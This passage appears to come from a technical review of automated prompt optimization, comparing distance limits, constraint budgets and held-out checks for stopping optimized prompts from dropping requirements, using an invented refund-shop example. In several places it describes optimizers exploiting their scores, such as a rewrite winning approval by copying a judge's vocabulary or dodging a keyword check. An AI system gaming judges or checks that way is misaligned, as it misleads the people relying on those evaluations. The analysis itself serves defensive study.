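Here $S_{\text{seq}}$ measures how much of the two texts matches in the same order, $S_{\text{jac}}$ compares their three-letter sequences and word pairs, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ measures word overlap, giving little weight to words such as "the". POaaS adds to the distance if more than a fifth of the numbers, quotations, web addresses and names in the original are missing. On clean requests, it rejects a typo correction if the distance is above 0.15 and a paraphrase if it is above 0.08, or 0.13 if the original was unclear. It also rejects any text more than 2.4 times as long as the original.

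These limits have the same weakness as plain edit distance. In the refund prompt, the formula gives a distance of about 0.04 for deleting "Never", which reverses the instruction, and about 0.2 for the faithful paraphrase "Do not commit the shop to a payment". The paraphrase limit would therefore allow the reversal and reject the faithful version. POaaS also uses a model to check each edit for changed meaning or dropped constraints, and this check may well catch the reversal.

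POaaS also leaves good requests alone. It calculates a quality score from four simple ratings between 0 and 1:

$$q(x)=1-\max\big(\text{typo},\,[0.70-\text{comp}]_+,\,[0.80-\text{flu}]_+,\,[0.70-\text{clar}]_+\big)$$

The ratings cover typing errors, completeness, fluency and clarity. $[z]_+$ is $z$ when positive and 0 otherwise. If $q$ is above 0.75 and the typing-error rating is below 0.20, POaaS returns the request unchanged, so these requests cannot drift. But the ratings depend on surface features such as length and repeated words, so POaaS would also return a fluent request unchanged if it contained a false statement.

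POaaS raised average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 63.7% to 66.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 70.1% to 71.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model. When Shim and colleagues deleted 15% of the words in each request, POaaS brought the smaller model's accuracy from 40.2% back up to 47.6%. Three conventional optimizers made the models worse, but they had to use the same small model to propose prompts, and they added thousands of tokens to each request, compared with 48 for POaaS. Shim and colleagues tested POaaS without each of its three components but never without the distance limit, so the limit's contribution is unknown.

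### Limits on the meaning

Embeddings should in principle allow a penalty to ignore harmless rewording. Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, used them to train a model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs so that it becomes more likely to produce the better one and less likely to produce the other. For each original prompt $x$, a program that imitates human preferences looks at the images from two rewrites and picks the better rewrite, $y_w$. Sem-DPO multiplies the usual loss for that pair by

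$$W(x,y_w)=\exp\big(-\alpha\,d_{\cos}(x,y_w)\big)$$

where $d_{\cos}$ is one minus cosine similarity. With $\alpha=8$, a winning rewrite at a distance of 0.05 keeps 67% of its influence on training, and one at 0.3 keeps 9%.

Ordinary DPO made the images match the users' original prompts less closely. This was measured with CLIP, a model that embeds texts and images in the same space. On three sets of prompts, images generated from the original prompts had CLIP similarities of 0.260, 0.260 and 0.268. DPO lowered these to 0.256, 0.248 and 0.255, while Sem-DPO raised them to 0.262, 0.263 and 0.273. Sem-DPO also scored higher than DPO on two measures of human preference. On individual prompts, Sem-DPO beat DPO on CLIP similarity 53.5% of the time, so the improvement is far from uniform.

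The weights also come from CLIP embeddings, so neither the method nor the measurement would catch a change of meaning that CLIP can't detect. Negation is the obvious worry. In Cao's polar bear example, the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.82 to the original and the negation has 0.94, so Sem-DPO would give them weights of 0.24 and 0.62. With those weights, the rewriting model would learn more than twice as much from the negation as from the paraphrase.

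Mohamed and colleagues describe Sem-DPO as keeping prompts within a "provably bounded neighborhood" of the original text. The proof rests on this inequality:

$$\lVert e(x)-E(G(y))\rVert\;\le\;\lVert e(x)-e(y)\rVert+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the distance between the original prompt and the image $G(y)$ that the generator makes from the rewrite $y$. The right side is the distance between the two prompts plus $\varepsilon$, the largest distance between any prompt and its image. The proof assumes $\varepsilon$ is small, which means the generator depicts every prompt accurately.

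Even with a perfect generator, the inequality doesn't limit how far the rewrite moves. If $y$ is 0.9 away from $x$, the bound is $0.9+\varepsilon$. The same inequality holds for ordinary DPO or a person rewriting the prompt by hand. Sem-DPO gives distant rewrites less influence in training, which seems to help on average, but it gives no guarantee about any particular prompt.

RiOT, from Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RIOT*, works sentence by sentence. After each rewrite, it compares the embeddings of the old and new sentences and merges the two versions. It keeps an old sentence if the new version contains a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. It adds a new sentence only if its similarity to every old sentence is below 0.5. For an old and a new sentence that are each other's closest match, this gives:

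| Similarity | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.75 | Kept | Discarded |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Discarded | Discarded |
| Below 0.5 | Discarded | Kept |

The first row has a useful side effect. If the proposer turns "Never promise a refund" into "Promise a refund", an embedding model will probably rate the two as close because embeddings are insensitive to negation, so RiOT restores the original.

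But RiOT doesn't protect a sentence that the proposer deletes, because a deleted sentence has no match. The middle row is worse, because if the proposer paraphrases the ban and the similarity is 0.6, RiOT throws away both versions and the merged prompt loses a requirement that the proposer had kept.

The merging step raised RiOT's accuracy on 100 grade-school mathematics problems from 68.8% to 81.2%. Without it, RiOT scored lower than TextGrad, the method it uses to write its candidate prompts, which reached 74.8% alone. RiOT selects whichever of three candidates is least predictable to a language model, so merging may partly repair damage from that choice.

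Results also depended heavily on the embedding model. With an older, weaker model, accuracy fell to 60.2%, the same as the seed prompt's. That model may have rated all sentences as so similar that RiOT kept every old sentence and never added a new one. A developer who changes the embedding model therefore has to set the thresholds again.

A distance limit is easiest to enforce when the prompt is not made of words at all. In some systems, the optimizer directly adjusts the vectors that a model would otherwise look up for each word. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, did this for a model that picks the next film, game or artist for a user from 20 candidates. They started each learned vector $p_i$ at the vector $a_i$ of a word in a handwritten prompt, and added this penalty to the training loss:

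$$\mathcal L_{\text{drift}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\big(0,\ \lVert p_i-a_i\rVert-\epsilon\big)$$

Each vector can move freely within a radius $\epsilon$ of its starting point and pays in proportion to any distance beyond that. (The full formula has one such term for the background text and another for the task instruction.)

With a radius of 0.5, every answer was a valid choice from the list. Without the penalty, the valid share fell to between 96.2% and 97.1%, and the share of answers that were both valid and correct fell by 3.6 to 3.9 points. Invalid answers began to appear after four or five rounds of training, when the vectors passed 0.5. A radius of 0.1 left too little room to improve on the handwritten prompt, and a radius of 2.0 was hardly better than no limit.

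Zheng and colleagues' work is the best evidence that staying near the seed can preserve one of its requirements, since the handwritten prompts included an instruction to choose exactly one item from the list. But training also rewarded the model for producing the correct item's title, so the score itself favored meeting that requirement. They then add an unrestricted vector for each user's tastes to the learned prompt, so the final prompt can lie outside the allowed radius around the seed. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which many companies don't provide.

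### Small changes in text, large changes in behavior

A text distance measures how much the prompt has changed, while the refund shop's customers see only the replies. Wahi gives a bound that shows what a limit on behavior could achieve. Let $g(p)=\hat J(p)-J(p)$ be the amount by which the score overrates a prompt. Let $d$ be the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the replies under the new prompt and those under the seed, a measure based on the probability of each reply under the two prompts. If the scorer's error on a single reply always lies within a range of width $M$, then

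$$|g(p)-g(p_0)|\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac d2}$$

The proof first shows that changing the prompt can change the average error by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two prompts in the probability of any set of replies. Pinsker's inequality then shows that this distance is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$.

Suppose the shop's score wrongly gives full marks to replies that promise a refund and is right about all others, so $M=1$. If 1% of replies under the seed and 5% under the new prompt promise a refund, and nothing else changes, then $d$ is about 0.041. Under the bound, the score can overrate the new prompt by up to 14 points more than the seed. The actual increase is 4 points, so the bound is loose, but it would rule out a jump to 48% of replies promising refunds.

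The bound holds only if $d$ measures differences in behavior, so a developer can't substitute an edit distance. Deleting "Never" changes 3% of the words but could change most of the replies, while a long addition about date formats might change almost none. To use the bound, the developer would have to estimate how likely each reply is under both prompts, which not every commercial interface allows.

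Even when distance is measured by behavior, a prompt farther from the seed does not necessarily have a more inflated score. Wahi shows this with a model that has three possible replies, all worthless, though the second wrongly receives a score of 1. One optimizer can choose only the seed's behavior or the distant behavior in the table, and another can choose only the seed's behavior or the nearby one.

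| Behavior | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | KL divergence from seed | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Distant | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Nearby | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The first optimizer can reach a divergence of 0.280, but its error never exceeds the seed's, which is 1/3. The second can reach a divergence of only 0.013, yet its error rises to 0.4 because it moves toward the reply that the score overrates. This increase of 0.067 is still within the 0.082 that the bound allows for the nearby behavior. The bound limits the size of the increase but doesn't show in which direction the behavior moved.

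A distance limit helps when the score overrates behavior that is rare under the seed prompt. In another of Wahi's calculations, with five possible replies, the score overrated two rare, poor ones. Unrestricted optimization first raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as those replies became more common. A restricted version, which Wahi uses as a stand-in for prompting, ended at 0.60. But when the score instead overrated a worthless reply that the model already gave half the time, true quality fell to 0.04 under the same restriction. These calculations use made-up numbers and don't test real prompts, but based on them, it seems reasonable to rely on a distance limit only if the seed seldom produces the behavior that the score wrongly rewards.

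### Small steps add up

Like HAPO's check on drift, a limit on each rewrite doesn't limit the whole run. If ten successive edits each change a different 5% of a prompt's words, half the prompt will have changed, although no edit broke a 5% limit. In general, for a distance such as edit distance counted in words,

$$d(p_0,p_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}d(p_{t-1},p_t)\;\le\;T\delta$$

so the only guarantee grows with the number of rounds. A shrinking limit doesn't help much. GPO's schedule, with a first limit of 50 words and a last one of 10, would allow 360 changed words over 12 rounds, enough to replace the refund prompt eleven times.

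The methods differ in which text they use as the reference.

| Method | What it compares | Reference text | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Number of changed words | Previous prompt | Request to the proposer |
| POaaS | Letters and words | User's original request | Hard limit |
| Sem-DPO | Embeddings of whole prompts | Original prompt | Less weight in training |
| RiOT | Embeddings of sentences | Previous prompt | Automatic merging |
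| Zheng and colleagues | Learned vectors | Handwritten prompt | Penalty beyond a radius |

If distance is measured from the previous prompt, small steps can take the search any distance from the seed. RiOT runs for 15 rounds, so a sentence with a 5% chance of losing its match in each round would have a 46% chance of lasting to the end. If distance is measured from the seed, the limit applies to the total change, however many rounds the search runs. But the search eventually reaches that limit, and can then improve the prompt further only by undoing an earlier change.

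*Learning, Fast and Slow* shows how small edits to a prompt can add up. Each cycle made small edits to the previous cycle's prompts instead of the original seed. For one task, predicting what a Python program returns, the 53-word seed gave the model its role, told it to trace the program step by step and asked for the answer as a JSON value. After 650 training steps, or roughly a hundred cycles, the prompt had more than 500 words.

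The new prompt keeps the role and the JSON format. Most of the additions are warnings about particular mistakes, and more than a dozen instructions now begin with "do not" or "never", where the seed had none. *Learning, Fast and Slow* compares the new prompt to a "checklist of don'ts". Many of the warnings seem sensible, such as the one against inventing a number when a calculation gets long.

A small edit can override what a user wants. For example, one addition instructs the model to work out the form of the answer from the program's code, "not from any natural-language 'output requirement'". That makes sense on this benchmark, where the correct answer is whatever the program returns. In a general coding assistant, the same instruction would mean ignoring users who describe the output they want.

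A total limit on text distance would have stopped this prompt long before step 650. Going from 53 words to more than 500 means an edit distance of at least 0.89 out of 1, even if every word of the seed survived. But the limit would also have blocked the useful warnings along with the harmful ones. It therefore seems better to use total distance to decide when to review a prompt than to reject it automatically. Wahi recommends recording a prompt's total length, its cumulative change, the examples added to it and any material copied from the evaluation. He also suggests measuring the change in behavior on a separate set of test items. A count of edits alone can mislead, since one edit may replace a whole section.

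### The seed's mistakes and the cost of staying close

A distance penalty discourages all changes to the seed, including corrections. If the refund prompt wrongly counts the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery, correcting it takes one word, so an edit-distance penalty is as large for the correction as for deleting "Never". RiOT would probably discard the corrected sentence and keep the old one, because the two are nearly identical.

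The penalty also counts against good rewrites. The next table applies a distance penalty to the refund prompts from the invented example. Distance here is one minus the word overlap with the seed.

| Prompt | Score | Distance from seed | Total with $\lambda=0.1$ | Total with $\lambda=0.2$ | Total with $\lambda=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Careful rewrite | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
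| Blunt rewrite | 0.90 | 0.87 | **0.81** | **0.73** | 0.64 |

The distance ranks the two rewrites correctly, since the careful one is closer to the seed, but no value of $\lambda$ makes the optimizer choose the careful one. It scores higher than the blunt rewrite only if $\lambda$ is above 0.42, and higher than the seed only if $\lambda$ is below 0.19. As $\lambda$ rises, the optimizer switches from the blunt rewrite, which promises refunds to almost half the customers, straight to the unchanged seed. Other distances and scores would give other results, but the problem is likely to be common. A thorough improvement and a thorough distortion both replace most of the seed's words, so the difference between their distances is small compared with the distances themselves.

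PrefPO gives a rough idea of how much staying close to the seed can reduce performance. With the instruction to make minimal changes, the share of requests that passed every test run fell from 82.4% to 75.7%. The difference is ten requests, about as many as the reduction in prompts flagged for hacking, and it could also be due to chance. Every seed in this test was a request that GPT-4o had sometimes failed, so staying close to it risked a larger loss than it would with a prompt that already works well.

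RiOT's results also suggest that keeping too much of the old prompt can reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the matching rule until RiOT kept nearly every old sentence, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 11.2 points. The old sentences presumably interfered with the new ones or repeated them.

The owner can avoid some of this problem by correcting known mistakes in the seed before the run starts. If the proposer keeps using its allowed distance on the same change and the change turns out to be right, the owner can add it to the reference text so that later prompts aren't penalized for it. Automatically replacing the reference with each new winner would again let small steps add up to a large departure from the seed.

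## Can requirements be built into what the optimizer maximizes?

A distance penalty depends only on the prompt's text. The refund shop's owner can instead measure a requirement directly, for example by counting the replies that promise a refund, and include that count in the score the optimizer maximizes.

The three main ways to combine such counts with the original score are a fixed weight for each requirement, a Pareto ranking, and a limit on violations with weights that change during the search. The third has done best so far, but only in small tests. All three protect only the requirements that are measured.

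### Fixed weights

Let $R(p)$ be the average score under prompt $p$, and let $C_i(p)$ be the cost for requirement $i$, such as the share of replies that violate it. A weighted sum looks for the prompt that maximizes

$$R(p)-\sum_i w_i\,C_i(p)$$

In the invented refund example, the careful rewrite scored 84% with no promises, the reassuring rewrite scored 88% with promises in 4% of replies, and the blunt rewrite scored 90% with promises in 48%. The blunt rewrite wins if the penalty weight on promises is below about 0.05, the reassuring rewrite wins between 0.05 and 1, and the careful rewrite wins above 1. Penalizing promises therefore works better than the distance penalty, which could not select the careful rewrite at any setting.

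The owner has to choose the weight before knowing what the optimizer will find. If the optimizer later found a prompt that scored 95% with promises in 4% of replies, the weight would have to be above 2.75 for the careful rewrite to win. Writing a permitted rate $\tau_i$ into the formula, as $w_i(C_i(p)-\tau_i)$, doesn't help, because it changes every prompt's total by the same amount.

### Pareto rankings

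A Pareto ranking compares prompts on several measures without weighting them. A prompt is Pareto-optimal if no other prompt is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The results of all Pareto-optimal prompts form the Pareto front, which helps a developer choose between trade-offs when there is no fixed limit to meet. *MOPrompt* (2025), for example, ranked prompts by accuracy and length and found one that matched the best accuracy of 0.97 with 31% fewer tokens.

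When there are limits, every prompt on the front can violate at least one of them. Suppose the refund shop's owner accepts promises in at most 1% of replies and missing citations in at most 10%, and the search has found the first three prompts in this invented table.

| Prompt | Correct | Promises a refund | Missing citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 25% |
| B | 85% | 3% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 48% | 98% |
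| D (found later) | 80% | 1% | 8% |

A has the fewest promises, B the fewest missing citations and C the most correct answers, so all three are Pareto-optimal, even though none of them is acceptable.

The Pareto-optimal prompts can all be unacceptable only while the search has found no acceptable prompt. This follows from the definitions in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026). If an acceptable prompt is not Pareto-optimal, some Pareto-optimal prompt is at least as good on every measure and is therefore acceptable too.

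The main weakness is that the ranking ignores the limits, so it doesn't steer the search toward prompts that meet them and can even discard one that does. The optimizer MOPO uses a standard rule called NSGA-II. When a front has more prompts than the rule can keep, it first keeps those with the best or worst value on some measure. If there is room for three prompts, it keeps A, B and C and drops D, the only acceptable one.

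### How CAPO adapts the weights

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, treat each limit as a budget and state the problem as

$$\max_p R(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(p)\le\tau_i\ \text{ for every requirement } i$$

CAPO, short for Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization, turns this into a total with one weight $\lambda_i$ per requirement:

$$J(p,\lambda)=R(p)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big(C_i(p)-\tau_i\big)$$

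It differs from *MO-CAPO* (2026), which uses a Pareto ranking of performance and running cost. Every weight starts at 1. In the standard settings, each round goes as follows.

1. CAPO tests the prompts in its pool on the task and on every requirement, and calculates their totals.
2. It draws four prompts to rewrite, favoring those with high totals.
3. A critic model summarizes the failures, grouped by requirement. The proposer receives this summary with the current weights and writes two new versions of each prompt.
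4. CAPO tests the new versions and ranks all the prompts by their totals.
5. It updates each weight, using the cost $C_i$ of the top-ranked prompt:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+4\,(C_i-\tau_i),\quad\text{kept between 0 and 10}$$

6. It keeps the six prompts with the highest totals for the next round.

A requirement's weight therefore rises while the leading prompt is over budget and falls while it is under. Here are two rounds with invented numbers and the same budgets as before, 1% for promises and 10% for missing citations.

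| Prompt | Correct | Promises a refund | Missing citation | Total, round 1 | Total, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70% | 0% | 4% | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| First rewrite | 90% | 11% | 6% | **0.840** | 0.794 |
| Second rewrite | 79% | 1% | 8% | 0.810 | **0.807** |

In round 1, both weights are 1. The first rewrite's total is $0.90-(0.11-0.01)-(0.06-0.10)=0.84$, so it leads despite making far too many promises. The weight on promises rises to $1+4(0.11-0.01)=1.4$, and the weight on citations falls to $1+4(0.06-0.10)=0.84$. Suppose all the new versions in round 2 do worse than these three. With the new weights, the second rewrite overtakes the first. It uses exactly its budget for promises, so that weight stays at 1.4, while the weight on citations falls again, to 0.76.

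This scheme responds too slowly when violations are rare. Suppose the budget allows promises in 1% of replies. One prompt scores 85% with promises in 2% of replies, and another scores 80% with promises in 1%. The second is within budget, but it wins only if the weight is above 5. An excess of one percentage point raises the weight by 0.04 per round, so getting from 1 to 5 would take 100 rounds, and CAPO runs for at most six. The owner can avoid this by measuring the excess relative to the budget. Two percent is then 100% over, so the second prompt wins from the start.

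CAPO returns the prompt with the highest total, which may still be over budget. Li, Shi and colleagues use a stricter ranking, which puts all prompts that appear acceptable ahead of the rest and orders those prompts by score. In the example, this ranking would choose the second rewrite in round 1. It seems sensible to let the weights guide the search and use the stricter ranking to pick the final prompt.

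### Results on customer-service tasks

Dong and colleagues tested CAPO on TAU2-bench, in which an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The score was the share of tasks completed. The budgets limited transfers to a human, tool calls beyond a reference solution, and prompt length. They set these budgets before the search, based on the seed prompt's levels on training tasks. GEPA and APO, which rewrites prompts using written criticism of their failures, received the same measurements, combined with a fixed weight of 1 for each requirement.

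The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed. Bold means that the prompt met every budget.

| Domain and task model | Seed | APO | GEPA | MOPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | **25.0** | 25.0 | **30.0** | 45.0 | **45.0** |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | **45.0** |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | **55.0** |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 45.0 | 75.0 | **62.5** |
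| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 40.0 | **37.5** | 32.5 | 45.0 | **50.0** |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 67.5 | **75.0** |

CAPO met every budget in all six settings. The seed, APO and GEPA each did so in one, and MOPO in none. A variant of CAPO that doesn't favor high totals when choosing prompts to rewrite met them all in three.

Meeting the budgets sometimes lowered accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' results, the best acceptable prompt beats the seed in five of six settings, counting the variant's 67.5 on Retail with GPT-5.1. In the sixth, Airline with GPT-5.1, the acceptable prompt scores 45.0 and the seed 55.0, although the paper says the two match. The seed was over budget there, so a developer who needed to meet the limits could not have used it.

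The test sets were small, with 20 tasks for Airline and 40 each for Retail and Telecom, so those 10 points on Airline are two tasks. Some results were also very close to the budget limits. On Airline with GPT-5-mini, CAPO's prompt led to 104.9% more tool calls than the reference, against a budget of 105%, and the standard error was about 9 points. On Retail with GPT-5.1, the seed failed with 50.5% against a budget of 50%. MOPO failed both Telecom settings only because its prompts were too long, in one case by 16 characters out of 5,000, which a developer could easily trim.

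The comparison also provides little evidence about well-chosen fixed weights, since Dong and colleagues tried only equal ones. CAPO has a setting to choose too, the 4 in the update rule. Of the four values they tested, only a value of 4 met every budget in both Airline and Telecom with GPT-5-mini. Still, adapting the weights seems to matter. When they showed the optimizer the budgets without adapting the weights, tool use on Airline was 206.6% above the reference, nearly twice the permitted excess.

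Measurement errors can undo the benefit. Dong and colleagues added random noise to the costs that CAPO uses to update its weights, but kept the ranking and the final test exact. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Airline exceeded its budget for tool calls and Telecom exceeded its budget for transfers. With a standard deviation of 2, Retail, the third domain, also exceeded its tool-call budget. Even the smaller standard deviation equals 50 percentage points on a violation rate, so ordinary sampling error would probably do less damage. But a faulty judge would also distort the ranking, which this experiment did not test.

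A budget that is too tight can worsen performance on another requirement. When Dong and colleagues cut the permitted excess in tool calls on Airline from 100% to 50%, the weight rose to its cap of 10, but the final prompt still led to 92% more tool calls than the reference. Transfers to a human rose from 20 to 95 per 100 conversations, perhaps because handing a customer over saves tool calls.

### Limits with a statistical guarantee

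CAPO counts a budget as met when the average on the test items is within it, but the true average may be higher. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, optimize the prompt of a model that screens messages for attacks. They require stronger evidence than CAPO does, accepting a prompt only if an upper confidence bound on its rate of missed attacks is below the limit.

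Suppose the refund shop's owner wants 90% confidence that at most 1% of replies promise a refund. For a single prompt, that takes 230 test replies with no refund promises. If the owner tests 20 prompts and wants the guarantee to hold for all of them at once, each needs 528, because more prompts give more chances for a bad one to pass by luck.

Certifying a fixed set of 20 optimized prompts produced no acceptable prompt in 4 of 12 settings. Jawad and colleagues' second method, CRISP, feeds the risk estimates back into the search. In each round, it rewrites a certified prompt to block fewer harmless messages and an uncertified one to miss fewer attacks. It also restricts the information the search receives from the certification data, so the guarantee remains valid. CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, and the rate of missed attacks on new data was always within the limit.

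Here too, catching more attacks meant blocking more harmless messages. On attacks hidden inside otherwise harmless text, GEPA's prompt for GPT-5.4-mini missed 40% of attacks and let through 95% of harmless messages. With a limit of 10% on missed attacks, CRISP's prompt missed 1% but let through only 78% of harmless messages. The guarantee covers one requirement and holds only if future messages resemble the test data.

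### When any violation scores zero

Han and Kim tried a simpler rule in their study of unscored requirements. They repeated the runs with a gate inside the search that scored any reply that violated a requirement as zero and returned the violation as feedback. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with the 200-token limit.

| | GEPA | TextGrad | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no gate | 53.6% | 51.7% | 40.6% |
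| Exact match, with gate | 47.4% | 37.7% | 18.6% |
| Strictly valid JSON, no gate | 19.2% | 63.6% | 32.7% |
| Strictly valid JSON, with gate | 73.7% | 78.4% | 9.5% |

For GEPA, the gate raised strictly valid JSON from 19.2% to 73.7% but lowered exact match by 6 points. For TextGrad, it raised valid JSON by less and lowered exact match by 14 points. GEPA's loss persisted at a higher limit of 1,024 tokens, where prompts scored 54.9% with the gate and 62.2% without it. The model reasoned before the JSON less often under the gated prompts, which may explain the lower accuracy.

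MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its gated runs on the two question benchmarks. The seed's replies usually had a code fence around the JSON, so its gated score started at about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0. A new prompt that gave better answers but kept the code fence would have scored no better, because the gated score gives no credit for progress on one requirement until the same reply meets all the others.

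That is probably only part of the explanation, because GEPA and TextGrad improved from the same seed. MIPROv2's proposer also received the violation feedback, and Han and Kim did not determine why the optimizer adopted none of the proposer's candidates. Before using such a gate, a developer should check how often the seed passes it. If most failures come from something harmless, such as the code fence, the developer can strip it in code or fix the seed first.

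### What the budgets leave out

An optimizer can still weaken any requirement that has no budget. The seed prompt for the Airline tasks ended with an instruction to generate "valid JSON only". Dong and colleagues set no budget for this instruction, and in CAPO's prompt, JSON is required only "when performing tool calls or conveying structured responses".

A budget can also produce a rule broader than the requirement. In another experiment, CAPO optimized a prompt for a general chatbot, with a budget for mathematics answers longer than 512 characters. The resulting prompt applies the limit to everything: "Every response must be clear, accurate, relevant, and ≤512 characters". Someone who asked this chatbot for an essay would get a paragraph, and none of the experiment's constraints would penalize that.

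Listing more requirements helps only up to a point. In *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026), the focus of a model's feedback on a prompt fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10 when the model had to cover several criteria at once. When Dong and colleagues gave CAPO nine budgets on Airline, the easy ones stayed satisfied, but violations of the limits on tool use and wordiness persisted.

A budget also permits violations up to its level. The chatbot's budget for failing to refuse harmful requests was 5%. The seed failed on 0.8% of them (about one of 128), and the prompt from CAPO's variant failed on 3.1% (about four), so the new prompt was less safe but still met the budget. If the owner of the refund shop doesn't want any promises, the budget should be zero, so that the weight can never fall.

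Budgets usually apply to averages, and *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost doesn't directly require each request to comply. The permitted 1% of promises could all go to customers with late parcels. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses this by training a model's weights to satisfy limits on individual examples. With a prompt optimizer, the owner could at least set a separate budget for each group of customers that might be affected differently.

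Finally, an optimizer can exploit the measure of a requirement just as it can exploit the original score. If the shop's check searches replies for "We will refund you", the reassuring rewrite passes because it makes the model write "Your money is on its way" instead. A model judge would probably catch that sentence, but judges have weaknesses, as in the production system where a rewrite gained approval by copying the judge's vocabulary. Dong and colleagues warn that an optimizer could satisfy superficial checks while remaining harmful elsewhere. A longer search against one check has more chances to find wording that the check misses.

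## Do held-out behavioral checks catch drift before a prompt is adopted?

An optimizer can't search for weaknesses in a check it never runs. The refund shop's owner can therefore let the optimizer finish, test the winning prompt on questions withheld from the proposer, and adopt it only if it passes. How much drift this catches depends on what the owner measures. Scoring new questions the same way as before catches prompts overfitted to their training examples, but a lost requirement shows up only if the owner tests for it.

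### New questions, same score

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* contains a clear case of memorization. Besides GEPA, it tested SkillOpt, which edits a file of advice that accompanies every request and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate selection set. For a set of mathematics problems, SkillOpt added a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case for triangles with sides 8, 15 and 17. Both apparently came from particular training problems. The score rose by 6 points on the 50 selection problems but by only 0.4 on 250 problems not used for training or selection.

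Gains usually shrink less than this. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports on 17 runs that returned an edited prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items used during optimization and 5.2 points on the test items. Accuracy fell on the test items in three of the 12 runs where it had risen on the optimization items.

A high score on new items shows that a change works generally, even if the author never wanted that change. The blunt rewrite of the refund prompt would therefore pass this kind of check. It gives every customer a short, definite verdict, so it should score about as well on new questions as on old ones while still promising refunds. Wahi makes the same point about model judges. New inputs can expose memorized cases, but they miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere, such as copying vocabulary it scores highly. The "sole objective" prompt from Liu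 and colleagues also beat its seed on 200 unseen tasks.

### A gate for requirements outside the score

Han and Kim tried a gate that checks the unscored requirements after the search. They tested up to three of the best candidates from each run on 150 validation items, plus 50 questions that could not be answered from the text. A candidate passed if its net regression was zero or lower on every unscored requirement. The gate returned the highest-scoring candidate that passed, or the seed if none did.

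On HotpotQA, all 21 optimized candidates failed the gate, so all nine runs returned the seed prompt. Violations fell back to the noise floor, but the whole accuracy gain was lost. Exact match was 18.7%, compared with 40.6% to 53.6% without the gate.

Rejecting those prompts is defensible if the developer can't raise the 200-token limit. But the violations came mostly from cut-off replies, so raising the limit would have been a better remedy than going back to the seed. Someone has to read the failed replies to find that remedy, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show that they were cut off.

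On SQuAD 2.0, the gate kept an optimized prompt in five of nine runs. Average exact match with the gate was 49.7% to 61.2%, depending on the optimizer, compared with 72.0% to 78.0% without it. The rejections here look harder to justify, because optimization had improved abstention on this benchmark and hardly changed answer length. A single item could decide whether a prompt passed. In three HotpotQA runs, even the seed failed by one or two items when Han and Kim retested it as a candidate.

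Someone also has to write the checks for a gate like this, and *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has a model write them from an agent's past work. For each saved skill, the model turns earlier successes and failures into tests that the answer is still right, that a necessary step still happens, or that a known failure does not recur. In one example, an edit improves how a skill ranks search results but drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same on inputs without duplicates, so only the test for that step detects that it is missing.

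An edit that passes every test replaces the old version. After a serious failure, the agent reverts to the old version. After a milder one, the proposer gets a limited number of attempts to repair the edit, and the tests stay fixed during these repairs. Of the versions admitted by fixed tests, 9% were regressions, compared with 24% for tests written with knowledge of the new edit. Across 12 combinations of method and benchmark, the system raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered it on new ones by 0.8 to 1.5 points. But the tests covered only 71% to 89% of the old tasks, leaving the rest unprotected.

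### How many test items are enough?

If a prompt violates a requirement in a share $q$ of replies, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent test items is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

With 150 items, that is about 2%. If the refund shop answers 10,000 questions a month, it could still make about 200 forbidden promises a month after a test that found none. The last column of the table applies the formula to the reassuring rewrite, which promises a refund in 4% of replies.

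| Test items, no violations | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that the reassuring rewrite shows no promise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 44% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 13% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Below 0.001% |

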